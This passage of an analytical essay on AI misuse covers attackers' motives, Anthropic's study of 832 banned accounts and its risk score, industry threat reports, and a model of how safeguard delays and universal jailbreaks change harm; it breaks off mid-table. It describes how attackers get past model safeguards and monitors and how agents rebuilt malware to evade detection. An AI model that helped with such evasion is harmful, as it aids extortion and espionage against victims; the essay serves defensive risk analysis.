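Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the clearest recent picture of attackers who want money. The company disrupted several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One breach took only hours from first access to bulk theft. The groups also searched very widely for victims. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. One would expect profit seekers to search this widely, since they rarely need a particular victim.

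One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security holes to two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted. This attacker apparently treated extortion and legitimate security work as two sources of income. The operator who scanned the apps acted carelessly, exposing the address of their own server and running a shop for stolen payment cards under a web address that imitated the French national police. Anthropic believes the web address was branding, which suggests some interest in notoriety as well as money.

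Fraud can take more patience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a "pig butchering" scam, in which criminals build a victim's trust before taking their money. The scammers often targeted American men in their 40s who worked in medicine and approached them by replying to their posts about golf. They used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and more like a native speaker's. Such a scam needs many ordinary messages but little forbidden information.

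Criminals share some methods. *Emerging AI Threats*, by the security firm Recorded Future, found several guides to using language models for crime. It also found that mentions of such guides and tools on criminal forums had fallen significantly, probably because criminals had become familiar with the technology. But beginners' guides are weak evidence about the best methods. Someone who makes money from a jailbreak has a good reason not to publish it, because the developer would then patch it.

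Sellers of illicit access make money by supplying other people with a way in, which can be a stolen account or a stolen *API key*, a code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. In a related case in the Anthropic report, the ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, and to continue work on the card shop. A seller could have rented that key to dozens of people instead.

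This trade means that a developer can't assume each account belongs to one attacker. Customers with unrelated motives might all send requests through one key, and the developer would see what looked like a single paying business. The amount an attacker spends also becomes a poor guide to how serious they are. A politically motivated hacker in the same report used stolen keys to sustain a campaign against several victims, so somebody else paid for the AI.

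### Work for a state

State operators have the strongest reasons to persist. Anthropic disrupted an espionage operation that it links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group. It found that the operation had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operators spent several days studying the vision system of one military drone. When security software detected their malicious programs, AI agents rebuilt the programs until the software no longer recognised them. A profit seeker might have moved on to an easier victim, but these operators wanted information that only certain victims had.

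They took great care to hide from those victims. For example, they stopped hijacked WhatsApp accounts from sending read receipts. Yet they did much of this work with Claude, where an American company could detect it. An attacker model should therefore treat fear of detection by the victim separately from fear of detection by the AI developer.

Influence operations can have a more bureaucratic motive. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. The team posed as Americans and wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. They reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, and planned backup accounts on social media. They also had ChatGPT polish their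 work reports.

Most of the posts OpenAI identified in the two operations it describes got little or no response. That would discourage someone who wanted an audience, but a contractor may only need to show the client that the work was done, in which case the contractor's persistence depends more on the contract than on success. The client can also be persistent. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a wider effort by Chinese law enforcement to suppress dissent as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained".

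### Violence and abuse

There is evidence that violent extremists use AI, but less about how they behave when a model refuses. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report that lone attackers have used models to plan mass shootings and bombings, and that terrorist groups have used them in combat and daily operations. They warn that attackers could look for a more compliant model if one refuses.

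Violent extremists probably vary more in persistence than any other group. The plots in Smith and colleagues' data took from less than a day to several years. Zhang gives the example of a small cell of homegrown extremists with little money or infrastructure but considerable knowledge and a long time horizon. A delay of a few hours would hardly affect such a cell, although it might stop someone acting on impulse. Their fear of detection is also unusual, because someone who expects to die in the attack or be arrested afterwards only needs to hide until then.

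A nihilist who wants destruction for its own sake is hard to place in the STIX list of motives. "Ideology" doesn't fit if the person has no cause to advance, and "unpredictable" doesn't fit a planned massacre because OASIS reserves it for truly random acts. In *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) argue that safety measures should follow more closely how violent extremists and nihilists use AI in practice.

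Broad political categories can hide such differences. Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (on non-state actors' misuse of AI and its effects on international security), group terrorist organisations and international crime syndicates together as non-state actors. This makes sense for diplomacy, since governments may be willing to cooperate against both. It is less useful for designing safeguards, because higher costs should discourage attackers seeking profit much more than those seeking to kill.

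Harassment can have quite different motives. The Chinese contractors in OpenAI's June 2026 report also asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li. The model refused to write personal attacks on Li, and the accounts tried to harass other commentators too. An individual associated with Chinese law enforcement had targeted Li earlier, so the campaign did not depend on one angry person. Somebody with a private grudge would have no employer to keep them going, but might know far more about the victim and refuse to switch to another target.

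AISI names child sexual abuse material as an emerging area of its work and is concerned about both proprietary and open-source models. The model's output can itself be the crime, so each blocked request prevents some harm unless the attacker succeeds on the next attempt. A weapons project, by contrast, may need only a few crucial answers. Severe criminal penalties also give offenders a strong reason to avoid services that keep records and to run an open-weight model on their own machines. Commercial services' records could therefore seriously understate the number of these offenders.

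### Why requests reveal little about intent

Defenders and attackers need much of the same information. To test whether models will help with crime, AISI uses both "explicitly harmful" and "dual use" requests, and either side could make the dual-use ones. For example, a security engineer and an extortionist may both ask how a particular weakness works. The attacker who collected rewards from extorted companies was, in a sense, both. If that person had told a model that the work was for a reward programme, the statement could have been true and still misled the developer.

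Even a fairly accurate monitor has trouble with dual-use requests, because most people who make them are harmless. Suppose a million people make such requests and 100 intend harm. A monitor that flags 90% of the harmful users and only 1% of the others will flag 90 attackers and 9,999 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of the flagged users will be attackers. These numbers are invented, but any serious threat that is rare among users creates the same problem.

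Aims also change during a conversation. One participant told Inie and colleagues about getting "trapped for an hour or two" in something they hadn't meant to try. Curiosity could turn into a harmful plan just as gradually, and the first requests would show no sign of the plan because it didn't exist yet. Conversely, a person may ask about a crime in anger and never think of it again.

The sophistication of a cyberattack used to help identify who was behind it, because only certain groups could run a complex operation. Anthropic now considers it an unreliable sign. The method used in the state-linked espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

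Developers learn more from patterns of behaviour over time than from isolated exchanges, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach based on such patterns. In its June 2026 investigation, the company considered the language of the prompts, the repeated use of police terminology and links between social media accounts. It concluded that one set of accounts was probably serving the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, but it could not establish which institution the operators belonged to. This careful investigation took place after the fact, whereas an automatic filter has to decide within seconds. The developer may also see only part of the pattern, because attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out.

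For *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, AISI analyses anonymised usage data for signs of misuse and asks experts on crime to play criminals. AISI knows the experts' intent because it assigned that intent, but it can judge the people behind the usage data only by what they typed.

### Whether to model motive at all

The main argument for including motive is that it predicts choices that resources don't. A criminal group and a state contractor might have the same staff, budget and skill with AI. If a safeguard doubled the cost of an operation, the criminals would have reason to look for another source of income, while the contractor might charge its client more. A developer that knew only their resources would expect the same response from both.

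Zhang leaves motive out of the six attributes and also avoids any reference to an attacker's identity or affiliation. An outsider could in principle check an attacker's budget or access to a laboratory but not their motive, so analysts who disagree about motive may have no way to settle it. The advantage of relying on checkable attributes is smaller than it was, though, because an observer can easily mistake the model's skill for the attacker's if AI lets one person run an operation that once needed a team.

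A stronger reason for leaving motive out is that wrong guesses can harm people. Because people can't see motives directly, they tend to infer them from nationality, language, religion or politics. The Chinese operators wrote in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs, but many of the dissidents they were harassing might do the same. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so anyone there would need a VPN or something similar. A filter that treated those two signs as evidence of bad intent would block the victims along with the operators. Assumptions about a whole group can also lead to surveillance. OpenAI reports that Chinese government entities asked for help with a proposal to track the travel of people categorised as "Uyghur-related and high-risk".

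Mistakes of this kind could spread between countries. In the dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* proposes that the United States and China share information about attempted misuse, including the likely intended outcomes and the people or groups possibly involved. This could reveal patterns that neither country would see alone, but a guess about intent may look like an established fact once it reaches another government. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan, adds that attribution is difficult and that state and non-state activity overlap, as the contractor working for provincial governments illustrates.

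These objections apply mostly to judgements about individual users. A developer can assume that some attackers want money and others want to kill, and plan its tests accordingly, without deciding which users belong to either group. It can then decide whether to block a request or close an account based on what the person has asked for and done.

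## What the records of banned accounts show

When a developer bans an account for misuse, it can study the record of what the person asked the model to do. These records are more direct evidence about attackers than expert surveys or histories of terrorist plots, because they come from people who tried to misuse AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

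Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. For each account, Guru and colleagues summarised the activity and matched the methods in the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 tactics in the catalogue. The median account involved 16 techniques.

### Preparation and live operations

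Most people sought help with preparing an attack, and far fewer with working inside a victim's network:

| Kind of help | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding the victim's defences, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malicious software | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | about 55% |
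| Gaining higher privileges or causing damage | 22.5% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Only 54 accounts used Claude for *lateral movement*, which means going from one compromised computer to others on the same network. An attacker can have a model write a data-collecting program in advance, so collecting data isn't necessarily an exception, even though it happens late in an attack.

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models less once they are inside a network and have to adapt to what they find there. The figures fit that conclusion, but they also fit the simpler explanation that many attackers fail earlier and never need help with lateral movement. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how many of the 832 got into a network.

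The mix of requests shifted slightly during the year, from preparation towards live operations. From the first six months to the second, observations of attackers looking up accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%, and those of automated data theft by 6.2%. Observations of attackers developing capabilities fell by 12%, and those of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or deliver malicious software, fell by 8.6%. The median number of techniques stayed at 16.

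### How Anthropic scores risk

Anthropic also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which runs from 0 to 100. It is the sum of the points for three signals:

- **Threat** (up to 35 points) covers how clear the person's intent is, how skilled they seem, what threat intelligence is available about them and how they try to avoid detection.
- **Vulnerability** (up to 35 points) covers how much the model could help with the harm and which interface the person used. Anthropic gives the most points for interfaces that can automate actions, such as its coding agent, Claude Code.
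- **Impact** (up to 30 points) covers the actual or potential consequences, as judged by investigators and by automatic classifiers.

"Vulnerability" here concerns the AI model, although the word usually means a weakness in the victim's defences. Anthropic sorts the totals into low, medium, high and critical tiers.

Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact to calculate risk. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will do harm, because an attack that lacks any one of the three will fail. Guru and colleagues instead wanted to know which people and techniques most deserve defenders' attention. They give the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working tool for attacking computers. Multiplication would give a risk of zero because the user has no harmful intent, but Anthropic would still want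 to know that its model had produced the tool.

An invented case shows how the two methods differ. Suppose a user says they want to extort companies and gets a model to write a working malicious program. The developer closes the account and finds no sign that the program ever reached a victim. An investigator gives the case 25 of 35 points for threat, 28 of 35 for vulnerability and 0 of 30 for impact. The additive score is

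25 + 28 + 0 = 53.

To multiply, the investigator first turns each number into a fraction of its maximum:

0.71 × 0.80 × 0 = 0.

The zero means this case should cause no harm, provided the impact really is zero. The 53 means the case deserves more attention than a typical one, since the average score in the study was 46.8. It doesn't mean that an attack has a 53% chance of success, or that the case is twice as dangerous as one scoring 26 or 27.

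The multiplied score is misleading here mainly because the investigator treated a lack of evidence as a zero. The user may have kept a copy of the program. If the investigator instead expected a fifth of the maximum impact, the product would be 0.71 × 0.80 × 0.2, or about 0.11. An analyst can keep multiplication and still avoid dismissing such cases, but only by estimating an impact nobody has observed, which Anthropic's sum doesn't require.

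Adding the scores has a drawback too, because very different accounts can get the same total. Another account with 18 points for threat, 18 for vulnerability and 17 for impact would also score 53, although its product is 0.15 and its user may already have harmed somebody. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. A developer can use ARiES to decide which accounts to investigate first, but shouldn't use the scores to calculate expected harm.

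### The rise in medium-risk accounts

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily. The increase is large, but it may not be enough to support that conclusion.

Almost all of these accounts were medium risk. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study by the American telecommunications company, includes an analysis of an earlier version of the same data, with 793 accounts up to February 2026. Fewer than 1% of them, at most seven accounts, were in the high or critical tiers. The change was therefore mostly from low to medium risk, and the top tiers had too few accounts to measure a trend in the most dangerous attackers.

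A threshold can also make a small change look big. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a figure invented for illustration. If the average rose by only about six points, the share above a fixed threshold would go from 33% to 56%.

Better detection could account for part of the rise from 33% to 56%. Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals that Anthropic uses to rate risk, and a more sensitive detector will produce more hits even if attackers behave as before. Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed. They also saw more people of low and medium skill using Claude in live operations, which fits the modest shift in techniques. Risk probably did rise, but by less than the percentages suggest.

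A larger share of risky accounts does not show that there are more attackers. To show that, Anthropic would have to compare the number of attackers in each period with the number of users and with how hard its investigators looked for them.

### Why skill was a poor guide

Skill was a weak predictor of risk in this study, even though developers' policies usually describe attackers by their skill. Because skill is part of the ARiES score, Guru and colleagues removed it and compared it with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques a person used was a similarly weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.27.

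The choice of interface also made little difference to risk scores. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, and people who used only the chat interface scored about the same as those who used only coding agents or connected their own programs to the model. Anthropic gives chat users fewer points for their interface, so they must have scored higher on something else.

The best predictor of an account's score was what its user asked for. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, nearly ten points above the overall average. A higher score is plausible for these accounts, since someone who needs help moving through a network has probably already broken into it. But the result is partly circular if Anthropic's scoring gives extra weight to such techniques, and Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest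 risk weight.

The weak correlation between skill and danger may understate the real one, for two reasons. Claude graded people's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and it may have mistaken its own competence for theirs. Random errors of that kind make a correlation look weaker than it is. The way accounts entered the study could have the same effect. If investigators notice people who are either very skilled or doing something plainly dangerous, the unskilled people they notice will mostly be dangerous ones, so skill and danger will seem less closely related than they are among attackers in general.

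Even so, the result is evidence against modelling attackers by skill alone. A developer that defended only against experts would have missed many of the accounts that most concerned Anthropic.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic gave the highest score, the maximum of 100, to the account of GTG-1002, its name for the operators of the espionage campaign it exposed in November 2025. They broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries but used only 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

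Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to *scaffolding*, the code and tools around a model that let it carry out a series of actions. GTG-1002 connected Claude Code to openly available security-testing tools and had it run much of the operation. The agent mapped the targets' systems, exploited a weakness, collected credentials and used them to move through a victim's network. It decided what to probe next without waiting for an operator and adapted to unfamiliar systems. The human operators set the overall direction and controlled the final removal of the data.

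ATT&CK has an entry for each of these steps but none for an agent that links them, so a list of techniques makes GTG-1002 look ordinary. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to extend ATT&CK. It is also developing ways to detect long chains of autonomous actions, which a filter that judges each request separately could miss.

Autonomy of this kind also makes scales such as Zhang's and RAND's less useful. They rank attackers partly by team size, but an agent can do some of a team's work. Attackers can also copy scaffolding, so someone who couldn't build it may still be able to use it. An attacker model should therefore cover the tools people can obtain as well as what they know.

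GTG-1002 is only one case, though, and its score doesn't isolate the effect of orchestration. The operators also had clear intent and broke into important targets, both of which raise an ARiES score.

### New abilities or faster old ones

The companies that publish threat reports disagree about how much AI changes. Guru and colleagues emphasise that people can now run operations that used to require great technical skill. Verizon, which worked with Anthropic on largely the same records, concludes that AI has so far mainly automated and scaled up techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

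Attackers mostly asked for help with things that existing tools could already do. For each technique they sought help with, Verizon counted the malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue that already used it. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the techniques were rare, meaning that at most one program or tool in the catalogue used them.

This is good evidence that attackers seldom asked for unusual methods, but it can't rule out new ones, because Guru and colleagues described every observation with an entry from ATT&CK, a catalogue that contains only known techniques. Verizon explains that "rare" means uncommon within the catalogue, not new.

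Microsoft's yearly *Digital Defense Report* (2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, quotes Microsoft's researchers as saying that "none of these represent new attack methods". They are concerned about speed and scale, because AI has cut the time attackers need to steal data and move through a network from days to minutes. Microsoft also lists the falling cost of sophisticated capabilities among its main findings. This may matter more than speed for an attacker model, since lower costs allow attacks by people who couldn't have afforded them before.

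OpenAI's reports mostly describe faster versions of old activities. In October 2025, OpenAI found that attackers were adding AI to their existing workflows rather than building new ones around it. For example, a scam network apparently based in Cambodia tried to use AI to work more efficiently and make fewer errors. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, noted that attackers had long used language models this way.

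OpenAI's October 2026 report gives a similar impression of influence operations. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that set up a fake research organisation. The operators used ChatGPT for tasks such as creating fake leaked documents, but they also recruited local researchers who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Most of the organisation's published material seems to have been the researchers' own work, so AI was supporting a traditional deception that still depended on people.

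The best evidence for new abilities comes from Google. In May 2026, its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case Google knows of in which an attacker had a zero-day exploit that the company believes AI helped develop. A *zero-day exploit* is a way of attacking a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), a criminal group planned to use it in a mass attack on a popular system administration tool. The group's mistakes in implementing the exploit probably interfered with that plan, and the tool's maker has since released a patch.

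This example goes beyond asking a model for a program that dozens of existing tools could replace. The kind of attack wasn't new, since skilled people have found zero-day flaws for decades. It was a new ability for this group only if its members couldn't have found the flaw themselves. That is hard for an outsider to establish, though their mistakes suggest that they hadn't fully mastered what they had.

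Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate what is new to the world from what is new to a particular attacker. Verizon's count of existing tools is about the first, while *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) is about the second. Developers mainly need to know what is new to the attacker, because the number of people who can carry out a well-known attack affects the risk even if the attack never changes.

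Saving time can also let people complete operations they otherwise wouldn't. A criminal who is willing to spend 100 hours on an operation won't complete one that takes 400 hours by hand. If AI does enough of the work to cut the person's share to 80 hours, the criminal can complete it, even though every technique in it is old. AI makes much less difference to someone willing to spend 1,000 hours, because they could have finished without it.

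### Evidence from actual breaches

When banned Claude users sought help getting into a network, phishing made up 44% of the techniques and exploiting software flaws made up 32%. These requests show what attackers wanted to do, but records of breaches are needed to see what worked. If AI made both techniques more effective, both should have become more common in successful attacks.

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers exploited software flaws in 32% of them, up from 18% the year before, while phishing stayed at 16%. Verizon suggests that AI may help weaker groups write fluent messages without fooling more employees. That interpretation is reasonable, but the data leave out fraud against individuals, where better writing might help more.

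Microsoft's figures are different. Coker reports that phishing rose from 7% to 23% of the ways attackers first got in, while social engineering (manipulating people) fell from 15% to 7%. Phishing is normally a form of social engineering, so Microsoft must have counted the two separately. Together they rose from 22% to 30%, much less than phishing alone, and some incidents may have moved from one category to the other. Microsoft's figures agree with Verizon's on software flaws, since attacks through applications exposed to the internet rose from 15% to 24% of Microsoft's incidents.

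Neither company's figures prove that AI caused the increase in exploitation. Attackers would have had more openings even without AI. Verizon found that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the most critical flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median organisation had 50% more of them to repair.

A developer assessing a model now shouldn't rely too heavily on the finding that attackers in 2025 mostly did familiar things, because later reports describe a shift to autonomous attacks. The breaches Verizon studied end in October 2025, and Verizon warned that its assessment of AI might be out of date by publication. By October 2026, Microsoft was describing attackers as starting to move to fully autonomous attacks, and it gave the JadePuffer campaign, which researchers had identified in July, as an example. The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026)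 is subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*. In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) also described attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks.

Google and Microsoft also sell security products, and Google promotes one of its own in its November notice. This gives both companies a reason to stress the danger, although it doesn't make the individual cases they report untrue.

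### Who is missing from the records

Anthropic could study only the attackers it caught, and careful attackers are harder to catch. Suppose there are 900 careless attackers and 100 careful ones, and a developer detects 80% of the careless but only 10% of the careful. Its records will contain 720 careless attackers and 10 careful ones. Careful attackers make up 10% of all attackers but only 1.4% of those in the records.

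Now suppose the developer gets better at finding careful attackers and detects 30% of them. Its records will then contain 30 careful attackers, or 4% of the total. Their share of the records will have nearly tripled without any change in the population of attackers. Anthropic has already used its findings to improve its detection of the highest-risk accounts, so a similar study next year would probably find more such accounts even if attackers didn't change.

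Anthropic also chose the 832 accounts because they had enough detail for a thorough assessment of the attackers' techniques, so they are not a random sample of the accounts it banned. People who asked one or two harmful questions and left would rarely qualify. This probably raises the median of 16 techniques, and it makes attackers look busier and more persistent than they are on average.

Guru and colleagues treat each account as one attacker, which won't always be right. Someone who opened a new account after a ban could be counted twice, and several customers of an illicit reseller might be counted as one. An account that shows an unusually wide range of techniques could therefore belong to one ambitious attacker or be shared by several people.

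The records also leave out whatever attackers do with other companies' models. OpenAI describes a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for another company's video model. The group with the zero-day exploit apparently didn't use Google's own model, Gemini, according to a passage from *Fortune* quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Google therefore didn't learn of the case by watching its own users. Some of the attackers in Anthropic's study may have written their programs with Claude and used another company's model inside the victim's network. In that case, the 6.5% figure for lateral movement would understate attackers' use of AI in general.

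Attackers who run open-weight models themselves leave no account records. If misuse of a commercial service drops, its safeguards may have discouraged people, or those people may have switched to an open-weight model. The service's records would look the same in either case.

The study also can't measure uplift, because it has no comparison group. A person who got help with 16 techniques might have managed 15 of them without AI, or none of them. ARiES includes only a judgement of how much the model could contribute.

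The records give a reliable minimum for what attackers have tried. At least 54 accounts sought help with lateral movement, and at least one group had an AI agent carry out most of an espionage campaign, so an attacker model that ruled out either would be wrong. Percentages calculated from the records are less reliable because they depend on who was caught. The records don't cover people who want to build biological weapons, since Anthropic selected these accounts for cyber misuse.

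The records are also a poor source for the persistence distribution, because the ban cuts the observation short. If Anthropic closes an account after three days, the person was willing to spend at least three days, but they might have given up that afternoon or continued for six months. The average time before a ban depends on both how persistent the attackers are and how fast the developer detects misuse. A developer that detected misuse twice as fast would record shorter attempts and could wrongly conclude that its attackers had become less persistent.

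## Calculating how much a safeguard's delay reduces harm

Most safeguards work by slowing attackers down. A red team can measure the delay, but the effect on harm also depends on how long attackers are willing to work and what they can achieve in the time they have left. Clymer and colleagues combine these quantities in an *uplift model*, a set of equations that turns the results of a safeguard test into an estimate of the harm an AI assistant adds each year. They designed it to model novices who work alone for weeks or months, and it suits other attackers less well.

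### The uplift model

The calculation compares three situations. In the first, the developer doesn't release the assistant ("none"). In the second, it releases the assistant without safeguards ("pre", for pre-mitigation), and in the third it releases the assistant with them ("post"). The inputs are:

- a: the expected number of attempts per year
- D: the expected damage from a successful attempt, for example in deaths or dollars
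- f_T(t): the persistence distribution, where t is the time an attacker spends on an attempt
- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t): the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds in each of the three situations
- Q: the number of harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time with the unprotected assistant
- E(r): the evasion cost of r requests, measured in time

The yearly risk in any of the three situations is

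R = aD ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt.

The integral is the average chance that an attacker succeeds. For each length of time, the analyst multiplies the chance of success by the share of attackers who try for that long, then adds up the results. Multiplying this average by a gives the expected number of successes per year, and multiplying that number by D gives the expected harm.

Some attackers would succeed without the assistant, so the uplift is the difference between two risks:

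U = R(post) − R(none).

The paper's formula for R(none) mistakenly uses p_pre, the success curve for the unprotected assistant, instead of p_none, which the paper defines as the curve for a world without the assistant. Using the formula as printed would mean subtracting the risk of the unprotected assistant from the risk of the protected one. The result would be negative whenever the safeguards had any effect, and a developer who copied the formula would conclude that releasing the assistant reduces harm. The calculations below use p_none.

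Nobody measures p_post directly. Clymer and colleagues derive it from the curve for the unprotected assistant:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Here r/Q is the time an attacker needs to work through r requests without safeguards, and E(r) is the time that safeguards add. Suppose a novice makes three useful requests a day, so 60 requests take 20 days, and getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 15 days. After 35 days, the novice has the same chance of success as they would have had after 20 days without safeguards.

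Threat experts estimate a, D, the persistence distribution and p_none. They use tests of the assistant's capabilities to estimate p_pre and Q. Only E(r) comes from testing the safeguards. Each red-team member produces a curve of requests answered against time spent, and the developer combines these curves and extrapolates. Red-team members keep their accounts during the main test, but whenever the developer would have banned one, it adds the delay a ban would cause to that member's time. A separate team estimates this delay.

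A developer can measure E(r) very carefully and still get a poor estimate of risk, because most of the other inputs are judgements. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They still think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, which seems right as long as the developer checks how much the risk estimate changes when the judgements change.

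### A worked example

Suppose that half of attackers spend one month on an attempt, 30% spend three months and 20% spend six, and that the safeguards double the time any piece of work takes. All these numbers are invented.

| Time spent | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with an unprotected assistant | Success with a protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |
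| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 8% | 3% |
| 6 months | 20% | 3% | 20% | 8% |
| Average | | 0.9% | 7.4% | 2.75% |

Because the safeguards double the time needed, someone who works for six months with the protected assistant gets as far as someone who works for three months with the unprotected one, and has the same 8% chance. The average for the protected assistant is

0.5 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 3% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.75%.

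Without safeguards, the assistant would raise the average chance of success by 7.4 − 0.9 = 6.5 percentage points. With them, the increase is 2.75 − 0.9 = 1.85 points, so the safeguards remove about 72% of the uplift.

Now suppose the attackers are more persistent, with 20% spending one month, 30% three months and 50% six months. The AI assistant, the safeguards and the red team's results are unchanged. Average success is now 1.8% without AI, 12.8% with the unprotected assistant and 5% with the protected one. The remaining uplift is 3.2 percentage points, 73% more than the earlier 1.85.

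The safeguards still remove about 71% of the uplift, almost the same share as before. A developer that reported only this percentage would miss the difference between the two populations. With ten attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success, the assistant adds $185 million of expected damage a year in the first case and $320 million in the second. A developer with a limit of $250 million could release the assistant in the first case but not in the second.

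Most of the remaining harm comes from the most persistent attackers. In the first population, the people who spend six months are a fifth of attackers but account for 1 of the 1.85 points. In the second, they account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points. Errors in estimating how many people give up after a few weeks therefore matter much less than errors in estimating how many continue for six months.

It also matters when the delay occurs. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes every attacker a month to find, and after that the safeguards cost them nothing. People with only one month now get nowhere, but people with six months have five months of unhindered work. If two months with the unprotected assistant give a 5% chance of success and five months give 16%, the average for the original population is

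0.5 × 0% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 16% = 4.7%.

The remaining uplift is 3.8 points, about twice as high as when the safeguards doubled everyone's time. The average attacker loses one month here and 1.3 months in the doubling case, where only attackers who were short of time to begin with lose less than they do here. The remaining uplift is higher here because a one-off delay takes little time from the people most likely to succeed. This is an argument for patching jailbreaks quickly, since each patch forces attackers to spend time evading the safeguards again.

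Measures outside the AI model change other terms in the calculation. Clymer and colleagues note that a society can reduce D, for example by hardening its infrastructure, or reduce attackers' chance of success whether or not they have AI. Halving D would halve both the remaining uplift in the example and the harm from attackers who never use AI, which no safeguard on an assistant can affect.

### A sudden universal jailbreak

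A safeguard that works on the day of release may fail later, when far more people are looking for ways around it. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which someone releases a universal jailbreak and the assistant suddenly behaves as if it had no safeguards. Novices start their attempts at random times, so some are partway through when the jailbreak appears and others haven't begun.

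In their example, risk rises after the jailbreak but takes three months to cross the developer's threshold. The developer has promised to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the assistant. Clymer and colleagues therefore conclude that the response is fast enough.

The delay arises because an attempt takes a long time even with a fully compliant assistant. In the simulation, when a jailbreak appears, attackers keep the progress they have made and continue at the faster pace. In the worked example, someone who has spent three months with the protected assistant has a 3% chance of success, which an unprotected attacker would reach in a month and a half. If the jailbreak appears then and the person continues for another three months, they will have made as much progress as an unprotected attacker would in four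 and a half months. Their chance of success might then be 14%, compared with 8% if the safeguards had held.

The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix counts the earlier progress twice, because it adds that progress to a new chance of success that already includes it. In the example, it would return 17% instead of 14%. The error makes the simulated risk too high, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion, but anyone who reuses the code should correct it.

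Three other assumptions matter more. First, the simulation assumes that once the safeguards fail, the assistant is no more dangerous than the unprotected version, which is reasonable. Second, it assumes that a person's further progress depends only on their current chance of success and the assistant they are using. Third, it assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when they start. This is harder to accept, because news of a working jailbreak could prompt people to start at once, and risk would then reach the threshold sooner.

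The one-month period also begins only when the developer identifies the problem. If attackers share a jailbreak privately for ten weeks before the developer notices, a response that takes another month will come too late. In the example, the developer has about two months to detect the jailbreak and one to fix it.

The three months result from the example's settings, and a different kind of harm could leave much less time. Clymer and colleagues say that a one-month response would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days. They leave such threats as an open problem.

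### Where the assumptions fail

The uplift model has six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. The table shows how well each assumption fits harms that take hours or days, and attackers who work in skilled groups.

| Assumption | Fast harms | Skilled groups |
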